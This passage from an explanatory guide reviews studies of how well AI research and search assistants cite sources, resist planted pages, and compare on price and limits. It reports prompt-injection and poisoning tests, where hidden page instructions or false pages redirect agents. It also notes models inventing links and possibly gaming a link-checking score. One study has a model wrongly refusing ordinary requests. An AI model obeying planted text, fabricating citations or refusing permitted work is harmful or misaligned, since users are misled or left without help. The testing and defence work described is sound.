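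The number of dead links in a report also depends on how many links it gives. Gemini Deep Research gave about 113 links per report, so a typical report had about 21 dead ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search gave about 16 links per report, of which one was dead.

The figures for invented links are less certain than those for dead ones. The paper describes them as lower bounds, but the archive doesn't hold every page, and counting a real page it never saved as invented makes the figures too high.

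Dead links are at least easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links while they wrote. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it, but most of the ones sampled were reachable. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

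The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model could score well by replacing a dead link to the right page with a working link to a page that merely covers the same topic.

### Pages on the right topic that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 general models on research questions at the accounting firm PwC. Each model wrote a report with links. Software then matched sentences with their links and fetched the pages, and a model judge decided whether each page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are seven of the 14:

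| Model | Links that work (%) | Pages on the right topic (%) | Pages that support the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

About half of GPT-5.4's links failed the factual check, although a reader who opened them and skimmed the pages would find almost nothing wrong.

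The team also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. The table gives the share of pages that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The decline is probably real, since it appears in both models, but its size is uncertain because the paper's tables don't give the number of citations behind each percentage. For example, 78.6% could mean as few as 11 out of 14.

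The way the software assigns links may also make long reports look worse than they are. When a passage has a single link at the end, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the page supports only the last of five sentences, the model scores one out of five. A human checker might count one good citation and four uncited claims. The measure therefore mixes precision with recall, so a low score doesn't show whether citations are wrong or missing.

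### Research mode against ordinary search

Those 14 models all ran as research agents, so the test can't show whether a research mode cites better than ordinary search. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by putting a set of 303 questions to nine services in August 2025. The set had 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

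GPT-5 judged every statement in an answer against every source the answer listed, whether or not the statement cited it. These judgements give two measures, citation accuracy and the share of unsupported statements. Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. The share of unsupported statements counts only statements that no listed source supports, so it is more lenient than citation recall. In the five-claim example, the Williams College claim would count as supported because the CV cited for the doctorate also names Williams.

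OpenAI's two modes give the closest comparison:

| Measure | GPT-5 with search | GPT-5 deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per answer | 34.9 | 141.6 |
| Citations per statement | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Citation accuracy | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 58.9% | 12.5% |
| Listed sources that the answer never cites | 51.7% | 0.0% |

The research mode did much better on both support and coverage, but its reports were much harder to check. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 200 citations per report, about 40 of them wrong, compared with 14 per ordinary answer, about 10 of them wrong. At two minutes per citation, checking them all would take more than six hours for a report and about half an hour for an ordinary answer.

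Other companies' research modes did worse on coverage. In You.com's research mode, 74.6% of relevant statements had no support in the listed sources, and in Perplexity's, 97.5% had none. The range for the two companies' ordinary search was 23% to 47%.

Perplexity's 97.5% is hard to believe. The same table implies about six citations per answer and lists 58% of them as correct, so several statements in a typical answer should have had support. The figures are consistent only if most of the correct citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. On *DeepResearch Bench*, 90% of the citations from Perplexity's research product were supported, so its score depends heavily on the questions and the checking method.

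Longer reports with more citations are therefore not reliably better or worse supported. OpenAI's research mode greatly improved support, but in the experiment with tool calls, support fell as the same model searched more. OpenAI's two modes may differ in instructions and training as well as in how long they search, which could explain the opposite results.

An answer with good citations can still be one-sided. On the debate questions, GPT-5's research mode presented only one side 55% of the time, compared with 70% for its ordinary search.

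### Whether the page is the original source

The best evidence on original sources comes from studies of news, where the original is usually easy to identify. These studies tested chatbots and AI search tools without treating research modes separately, so they can't show which kind of system is better at finding original sources.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories in six languages and asked every chatbot each question on the day its story was published.

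| Chatbot | Answers with at least one link (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.8 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| Grok 4 | 88.1 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Chatbots that linked more often weren't clearly more accurate (rank correlation 0.31), though six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In a smaller test without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average.

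Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never did. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to copy its site, and a company that complies will have fewer BBC pages to cite, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Grok was better at finding sources. The other chatbots often found the same facts elsewhere.

An answer can match its cited source and still be wrong if the model used a different source from the one the question was based on. One question came from a BBC Hindi article that put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but models answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues attribute about a third of all errors to sources that were relevant but had different details. A checker who looked only at whether the citation supports the answer would miss these errors.

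A second audit from early 2026, by McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, looked at whether chatbots credit journalism. The part of the study with web search covered 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets, according to the Centre's *AI News Audit*. In that part, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, full report, 2026). The 52% includes links to any Canadian outlet, so fewer answers may have linked to the one that published the story. When the question mentioned a particular outlet, answers named the source 74% to 97% of the time, according to the Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026).

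### The news studies of 2025

Many of the figures people still quote about AI and news come from two older studies. One is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in the Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. According to TechRound, they chose excerpts for which an ordinary web search returned the article in its top three results.

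In a study of news attribution, AI search engines gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution* reports error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites, according to beSpacific's list of findings.

The 60% figure measures only the ability to identify an article from a quotation, though people sometimes quote it as the share of AI answers that are wrong or badly cited. A tool could fail to identify the article and still cite suitable pages when someone asks an ordinary question.

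The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC used more typical questions. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major accuracy errors affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That article's headline is misleading, because many of the 45% had a sourcing problem but no factual error. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

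The EBU planned to continue the research, but in July 2026 it was still using the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

More recent tests don't replace the earlier one. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but this combined figure doesn't show how many failed on sources. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact scored chatbots' answers by hand over ten weeks, using only 22 questions, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says the chatbots attributed claims inconsistently.

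### Automatic checking

Checking by hand is too slow for tens of thousands of citations, so most large audits use software. The software splits the answer into separate claims, fetches each cited page again, and uses a language model to judge whether the page supports the claim.

*Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a judge to check whether cited sources support a claim. The judge is instructed to keep every name, number, date and qualifier in the claim, and to use only the text of the sources. A paraphrase counts as support, but being on the same topic isn't enough. A page that gives only a company's launch date supports half of the claim that the company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. If a second page gives the $10 million, the two together support the whole claim. The judge therefore checks cited pages both separately and together, because checking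 each page only on its own would reject two useful citations.

A checker can't always retrieve the text that the system read. About 15% of the links in DeepTRACE led to pages that were missing or behind paywalls, so its software couldn't read them. DeepTRACE left these links out of the scores that needed the page's text. A page may also have changed since the system read it.

Few audits measure how often the judge is wrong. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but give no error rate. Venkit and colleagues had two people repeat 100 of the judge's checks and found a correlation of 0.62. If the people and the judge each found support in half of the cases, a correlation *r* between their yes-or-no verdicts would correspond to

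agreement = (1 + *r*) / 2

or 81%. On that assumption, the judge disagreed with people about once in five checks.

Errors of this size distort scores. If the judge is right 81% of the time whether or not the page supports the claim, and the true share of good citations is *p*, it will report

0.81*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*)

An answer with 90% good citations would score 75%, and one with 30% would score 38%, so random errors would shrink a true gap of 60 points to 37. Such errors therefore can't easily explain the 48-point gap between GPT-5's two modes, and the true gap may be larger. But the research mode's score of 79.1% is a poor estimate of the share of its citations that were good.

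The same judge would somewhat help a person checking a single report. If the report had 90 good citations and 10 bad ones, the judge would flag about 8 of the bad ones and 17 of the good ones. The person would read about 25 pages instead of 100, but would miss about 2 bad citations.

Other checkers assess whether a claim is true, which can require looking beyond the cited page. The *DeepFact* (2026) checker reads the whole report for context, searches the web for documents, and generates follow-up questions about details that a summary might omit. It can also challenge human labels in its test set, which experts then review because people make mistakes in this work too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes ReportBench, a test that checks cited claims against their sources and uncited claims against the web. According to the survey, no test yet covers every step from the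 claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### WANDR

Perplexity's WANDR (2026) uses automatic checking to score large collections of facts. According to gmagazine, it has 500 tasks, such as mapping the competitors in a market. A system has to find many items and give evidence for each. There is no fixed list of answers, so the grader reopens every cited page and checks the claims against it.

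Video Highlight's *The Most Brutal AI Benchmark Ever Made*, a summary of a video about the test, gives Perplexity's system a score of 0.36, Anthropic's about 0.25 and every other system less than 0.13. Up to 68% of cited pages didn't support the claims they were cited for. On a stricter score, even Perplexity's system earned full credit for only about one in seven of the records a task needed.

The low scores are plausible, but the ranking needs an outside check. Perplexity had used WANDR internally before releasing it, so it had time to improve its own system on these tasks. In the post announcing the release, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, also called the company's research harness the best available.

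Anthropic later reported 82.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, far above the 0.25 in those first results. Better models may explain part of the rise, but a buyer would need to confirm that the 82.1% and Perplexity's 0.36 use the same metric before comparing them.

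## Dealing with false and manipulated web pages

An answer can match its cited page and still be wrong if the page itself is wrong. If a profile of McMullen wrongly lists Harvard for his first degree, an answer that repeats the error and cites the profile will pass any check of whether the cited page supports it.

The longer a system searches, the likelier it is to meet such a page. To estimate how common poor pages are, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 queries of the kind ordinary people might send, ran them through Google and had the model judge the top results. It flagged 380 of 8,933 pages (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. If a share *q* of results is unreliable and a model reads *n* of them, its chance of reading at least one is

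*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the share of bad pages, *q*, is 4.3%, the chance of getting at least one is 36% in 10 results and 89% in 50. This estimate is rough, because bad pages cluster around certain topics and a content farm may have the relevant fact right. Reading more pages also gives the model more chances to find one that contradicts the error.

### How one false page redirects a search

A task from *DRNOISE* (2026) asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document states the right answer, Brindle Components, so the model has to combine a supplier directory with certification and delivery records. The researchers then add a short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication as the answer.

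Suppose the review appears in the first set of results. The model then searches for Orison's certificate, when it might otherwise have looked for a list of certified suppliers. It finds the certificate, takes it as confirmation and never opens the delivery records, which would have shown a late shipment. If the user also wanted the supplier's prices and address, the model would spend its remaining rounds researching the wrong company, even though every citation in its report could be accurate.

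Across 100 such tasks, adding the false page cut GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. On 68 tasks, the model switched from the right answer to the planted one. In all 68, it had retrieved some true records, but it had retrieved a complete set in only 10.

A page can also misdirect a search without supplying the final answer. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) describes a run in which Tongyi DeepResearch had to find a compound's identification number in a chemical database. A planted page gave the figure 325.8, which the model identified as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

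### Kinds of unreliable page

| Kind of page | Example | Why it is hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A profile gives McMullen's first university as Harvard | The site is usually reliable |
| Outdated page | A page from 2013 states that no woman has won the Fields Medal | It was true at the time |
| Copies of one source | Ten sites repeat one article's claim that Wiles won the medal | They look like ten confirmations |
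| Machine-written filler | A generated biography contains invented details | It is fluent and on topic |
| Content aimed at AI search | A tutoring company publishes a ranking with itself in first place | It matches the user's question closely |
| Instructions to the model | Text on a page tells the model to recommend a product | Human readers may not see it |
| True answer to another question | A page names the university where McMullen took his doctorate | Nothing on it is false |

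Models are more likely to repeat a false value from search results when it is outdated or otherwise plausible. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a search tool and 418 factual questions, then altered the answers in the search results. The models repeated the false value 68% of the time when it had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor, but only 13% of the time when it was unrelated, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. Even on questions a model could answer correctly without searching, it repeated the plausible false value 56% of the time. The team had rewritten the search results to fit the false value, so the models probably saw less contradiction than they would on the open web.

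Copies of a false claim do harm partly by crowding the true answer out of the search results. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added reworded copies to a collection of Wikipedia passages. One copy overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that four models had got right, and eight copies overturned 58% to 66%. Each search returned only three passages, so the copies could fill the results, and the models became much less likely to reach the passage with the true answer.

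In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of planted web pages with ten results per search, in a test they call SearchGEO. Repeating the same page made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. But when the planted pages seemed to come from different sources, the share of answers recommending the promoted product rose from 39% with one page to 77% with three.

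Pages that contain instructions to the model are a security risk as well as a source of errors, because a model that obeys them may act against its user. In SearchGEO, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average across 13 models. *SafeSearch* found that results varied widely among older models. In the same harness, planted instructions succeeded 79% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and never with GPT-5. False statements of fact are now the larger problem. When SearchGEO's hidden text contained false evidence instead of instructions, its success rate with Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2.3% to 18.2%.

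### Grokipedia and imitation newspapers

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, Elon Musk's machine-written encyclopaedia. Grokipedia has several of the problems in the table. According to Techdirt, it started from copies of Wikipedia articles, so a claim that appears in both may come from a single source. A Lawfare investigation described by Techdirt found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. Users had proposed adding SpaceX's June stock market flotation to the company's article, and weeks later the edit was still "in review".

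Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also credits the site with finding obscure details, so blocking it would lose some true information. A citation to Grokipedia therefore doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Such citations seem fairly rare. According to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), the marketing data company Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

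Imitation local newspapers appeared far more often in tests before the 2026 US midterm elections. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited sites that looked like local news outlets but promoted Democratic candidates in 19 responses, about half the total. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes one of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about the same candidate.

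NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, found much the same with seven chatbots. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The individual statements may have been accurate, but voters could not tell from the answers that a campaign's supporters had made them.

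### Planting bad pages in search results

To measure how often a planted page changes a system's answers, researchers run the same questions with and without the page. They usually do this in a simulated search so that nothing false reaches the real web.

| Test | What the team planted | Systems | How often the false content prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeSearch* | One bad page, in the first search only | 17 models, 3 harnesses | 4.6% to 90.5% of cases |
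| SearchGEO | One to three pages promoting a product or service | 13 models | 0% to 31.4% of cases |
| *DRNOISE* | One page stating a false answer | 4 strong models in one harness | 73% to 98% of questions otherwise answered correctly |
| Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* | One document supporting a false conclusion | 3 models, 2 research harnesses | 54.7% of reports on average |

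These figures don't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong. *SafeSearch*, for example, kept only cases in which a planted page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without planted pages, asking it 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google. Searching changed 46 answers, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

*DRNOISE* is severe for another reason. The false page states an answer outright, while the true answer has to be pieced together. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records and the false page at once, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 12 when it had to search. The model could usually weigh the evidence but didn't gather enough of it.

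In *SafeSearch*, the harness had a large effect on how often the model followed the bad page. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 90.5% of cases when the harness searched once using the user's exact words, in 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches, and in 57.4% in a deep research harness. The deep research harness also searched more, so Dong and colleagues compared the last two harnesses with equal search budgets, first letting the model stop early and then making it use every search.

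| Harness | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses searches, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Model chooses searches, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

When both harnesses ran the same number of searches, the simpler one did better. Raising its search limit hardly helped when the model could stop early, because the model rarely used the extra searches. However, the team planted the bad page only in the first search, so later searches could only dilute it. On the open web, later searches might bring in more bad pages.

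Zhu, Li and colleagues found that 40.5% of reports adopted a document's false conclusion when the document was available before research began, but 85.5% did when it arrived just before the writing stage. This may be because a late page leaves little time to find contrary evidence. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a different result from DeepHalluBench, a test in which agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. Early pages may influence the search more, even if a model is more likely to accept a late one.

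A model that resists one kind of bad page may accept another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted product in SearchGEO, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, repeated plausible false values about half the time in the test by Yang, Song and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash did worst in SearchGEO and best of three models in *Lazy Grounding*. This may be partly because a model asked to recommend a product can use prior knowledge of brands, but it has no prior knowledge of the supplier records in *DRNOISE*.

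Commercial research products are largely untested. Zhu, Li and colleagues did test Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one misleading document and 54% when given three. However, they had to supply the documents as local sources, which the product may give more weight than web pages.

### Whether search training makes models easier to mislead

Search training seems to have made small, older models somewhat more likely to be misled by false claims. In *EchoSpec*, eight copies of a false claim overturned 59% of the correct answers given by Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. For seven search-trained models, the figure ranged from 59% to 73%. Four did at least 10 percentage points worse than Qwen2.5-7B, and the other three were within about 3 points of it. With a single copy, the results were mixed.

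Search-specialised models are usually rewarded for a correct final answer, which probably encourages them to stop at the first passage that states one. Yang, Zeng and Li trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with this reward. When they deleted the evidence needed to answer a question, the original model declined to answer 47% of the time, while the trained versions declined only 3% to 14% of the time.

But search training can also make a model more resistant. The team trained another version on collections with planted copies and deleted evidence, and penalised wrong answers more than refusals. Eight planted copies then overturned only 29% of its correct answers. The drawback was that the model also declined to answer 28% of questions whose evidence was intact.

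*Lazy Grounding* compares a larger specialised model with two general ones in the same harness. The planted pages contained true information but answered a slightly different question from the one asked. The table shows results averaged over four tests of 100 questions each.

| Model | Kind | Fall in accuracy (points) | Gave the other question's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Search-specialised | 8.9 | 24.7 |
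| GPT-5 mini | General | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.3 | 9.3 |

Tongyi's search-specialised model did about as badly as GPT-5 mini, so the difference between the two general models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini, was much larger than any effect of specialisation visible here. In a sample of 100 questions, Tongyi's model opened a planted page in 74 runs and Gemini in 2, although the pages appeared in both models' search results every time.

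None of these experiments includes the strongest specialised models of 2026, such as MiroThinker-H1 and AREX-2, or compares a company's research product with its ordinary assistant. It is therefore unknown whether search training makes a current model easier to mislead.

### Defences and what they cost

Restricting a search to approved sites is the most direct defence. It would exclude the Kalamazoo Beacon, but also genuine small newspapers that nobody had approved. A list limited to encyclopaedias and major news sites would exclude McMullen's own CV, the best source for his first degree. Errors and outdated pages on approved sites would still get through. None of these tests measured how much information an approved list loses on the live web. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), excluding documents with low credibility scores worked less well as the share of misinformation grew. The researchers' method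 held up better, possibly because it kept true facts from low-scoring documents.

Software can also filter results page by page. In *SafeSearch*, a filter run by GPT-4.1-mini caught 44% of the bad pages and roughly halved the planted content's success rate. But filtering can't supply a page that the search never found. In *EchoSpec*, a filter that removed groups of similar passages reduced the share of answers overturned by eight copies from 59% to 23%, but accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.4%.

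Ranking sources by reliability keeps more information than excluding unreliable ones. Models already do this to some extent. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer on 84% of the questions it had otherwise got right when the claim came from a trade review, 83% when it was presented as an official audit report, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. A ranking based on appearance therefore favours a well-presented fake over a forum post by someone who knows the facts. Yang, Song and colleagues found that labelling a source as low-reliability helped somewhat, reducing adoption of the false answer in every model they tested with the label.

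Confirming a claim with several sources works only if the sources are independent. If each page has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that two independent pages both make it is 0.05², or 0.25%. If the second page copied the first, the chance is still 5%. SearchGEO exploited this with planted pages that imitated several unconnected sources. A checker needs to trace each page to where its information came from, and count two articles that both rely on Wikipedia as one source.

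The drawback is that true facts with only one source go unreported. One method tested in *EchoSpec*, in which models debate the retrieved passages, declined to answer 76% of questions even when no false claims were planted. Chen, Ren and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten requests, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten usefully, but when the team planted fake pages, it recommended an invented add-on every time.

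Telling a model to check its evidence is cheap and helps a little:

| Test and model | False answer adopted, no instruction (%) | With instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 | 84.0 | 69.1 |
| SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 |
| SearchGEO, MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 |
| *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, three models | 60 to 76 | 37 to 57 |
| *Lazy Grounding*, GPT-5 mini | 20.7 | 14.3 |

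*Lazy Grounding* tested an instruction to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it, and accuracy without planted pages stayed at about 64%. *DRNOISE* tested a more specific instruction, to check summaries against the underlying records, which raised correct answers from 12 to 67 out of 100. But the researchers wrote that instruction knowing what the trap was. Zhu, Li and colleagues also had a second agent check finished reports, which lowered adoption to between 20% and 58%. That agent searched the same pages as the first, so it could find the false document again and accept it.

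To treat page text as data, the harness presents everything from the web as material to read, never as commands to follow. This should lose very little information, although a model that ignored every instruction on a page might also ignore a notice to use a corrected version. Planted instructions have a low success rate in tests, which suggests that recent models already make this distinction fairly well, but the tests don't show how much the harness contributes. The defence doesn't protect against false facts, because they are part of the material the model is meant to read.

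## Choosing a system and deciding how much to check

Every defence against bad pages takes time or loses information. Checking citations also takes time, and checking every link in a long report may take longer than doing the research by hand. Which system to use, and how much of its answer to check, depends mostly on the kind of question and how serious a mistake would be.

### Start with the question

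| Kind of question | Example | Try first | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Where did Curtis McMullen take his first degree? | General assistant with ordinary search | Citing the original source, and admitting when it found nothing |
| Chain of facts | Which 2014 Fields medallist had an adviser with the medal, and where did that adviser first study? | General assistant at a high reasoning setting | Persisting after failed queries, and dropping wrong candidates |
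| Exhaustive list | Which medallists had an adviser who also won? | Several separate runs over a defined set of sources | Recall, and warning when the list may be incomplete |
| Open report | Why does the medal have an age limit, and how has it affected who wins? | Deep research product, or a strong general assistant asked for a report | Coverage, supported citations and a length the reader can check |

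For a single fact, a research mode adds minutes of waiting and pages of text, and the earlier comparisons don't show that it is reliably more accurate. OpenAI recommends search or ordinary chat for urgent questions.

For a question that needs a chain of searches, it helps to ask the system to list each step on a separate line with its source. The user can then check the steps in order and stop at the first mistake, because the later steps depend on it. BrowseComp scores are a better guide for this kind of question than for the other three.

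Users can often break a request for an exhaustive list into simpler questions. For example, an official list of Fields medallists already exists, so a user can start from it and ask who advised each person. The system then has to find one fact per person, and the user can see which answers are missing. Output format also matters. Google's research agent can't return structured data, such as a table that other software can read directly, so someone has to extract the list from a report.

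For an open-ended report, a misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the search begins. ChatGPT and Google's agent both let the user edit the research plan. Google also suggests telling the agent how to handle missing data, for example by stating that a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it.

A self-hosted search-specialised model could suit any of the four if the documents are confidential or the requests very numerous.

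### A small trial with known answers

Published scores come from other people's questions, so a buyer should also test two or three systems on questions of their own. Someone first works out the answers by hand. Each system then gets the same wording, the same permitted sites and three attempts at each question. Commercial products rarely let users set the number of search rounds, so it is more practical to give every system the same limit on cost or waiting time.

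| Kind of question | Possible trial | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 20 facts, including some that changed recently and a few that nobody has published | Right, wrong or no answer |
| Chain of facts | 15 chains of three or four links, at a short and a long time limit | The first wrong link |
| Exhaustive list | 3 lists that a colleague has already completed | Recall, precision and any warning about gaps |
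| Open report | 4 familiar topics, each with ten required points written in advance | Points covered, support for a sample of citations, and minutes spent checking |

Wrong answers and missing answers need separate counts. A missing answer costs the user another search, while a wrong one may go unnoticed.

For reports, *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) offers criteria that researchers can adapt to their own purpose. In its trial, two well-known tools summarised research on underrepresented groups. The tools didn't make clear how they had chosen the papers, and their summaries didn't represent the field fully. A general test might well have missed this, because only someone who knows the field would notice which papers are absent.

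A trial this small can rule out a bad system but can't show which of two good ones is better. If two systems each answer about half of 20 questions correctly, their scores need to differ by about 31 percentage points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A perfect score doesn't prove that a system is reliable, since one with a 14% error rate has about a 5% chance of answering all 20 correctly. Repeated attempts show whether a system is consistent, but it can give the same wrong answer three times.

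When nobody has a complete list to compare with, two separate runs give a rough estimate of what is missing. If the first run finds *a* correct items, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*

Suppose the runs find 40 and 36 items, with 30 in common. Together they have found 46 different items, and the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 30, or 48. That suggests two are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because the formula assumes the runs are independent, but two runs tend to find the same easy items. Using two different systems reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

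### Prices, waiting times and limits

These were the terms in the second half of 2026:

| Option | Price | Typical wait | Usage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | Available on the free plan | A few seconds | Depends on the plan |
| ChatGPT deep research | Limited on the free plan, more on Plus ($20 a month) and Pro ($100 to $500) | 5 to 30 minutes | Depends on the plan |
| Claude Research | Paid plans only | Minutes | Shared with ordinary chat |
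| Deep Research in the Gemini app | Free and paid plans | Minutes | Shared with other features |
| Google's Deep Research agent, for developers | About $1 to $3 per task | Usually under 20 minutes, at most 60 | Pay per use |
| Google's Deep Research Max, for developers | About $3 to $7 per task | Usually under 20 minutes, at most 60 | Pay per use |
| OpenAI or Anthropic model with web search, for developers | $10 per 1,000 searches, plus tokens | Depends on the number of rounds | Pay per use |
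| Self-hosted search-specialised model | Computing, plus any search fees | Depends on the hardware | The hardware's capacity |

Subscribers often can't tell in advance how many reports they will get. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* page described the deep research allowance as "limited" on the free plan, "expanded" on Plus, which costs $20 a month, and "maximum" on Pro, but gave no numbers. The app shows users how many tasks they have left, and a fixed monthly allowance resets 30 days after its first use.

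Google used to publish exact limits for Deep Research. In April 2026, they were 5 reports a month without a subscription and 12, 20 or 120 a day on its three paid plans. Since May 17, Google has instead counted the computing each request uses. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, and Deep Research uses it up faster than ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* gives a similar warning about Claude's Research feature.

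These limits can interrupt a job. In the blog post *Claude.AI Pro Plan quotas too small for deep research* (2026), a subscriber to Claude's $20 plan describes trying to research a merger of two energy companies. Research with Opus had previously used up the whole allowance, so the subscriber chose the smaller Sonnet 4.6, but the run still hit the limit before it finished. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to check the remaining allowance before starting research with a deadline.

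The allowance that comes with a subscription can also shrink over time. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, new subscribers to the $200 plan get less than earlier ones did, and existing subscribers were due to move to the smaller allowance after October 29.

Developers pay for what each request uses, and the cost varies widely by model. Suppose a request makes 10 searches, reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000, including its reasoning. At the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, it would cost about 11 cents with gpt-6-luna, 35 cents with gpt-6.1-sol and $1.35 with gpt-6-astra. Each total includes 10 cents in search fees, at $10 per 1,000 searches. Anthropic charges the same rate for searches.

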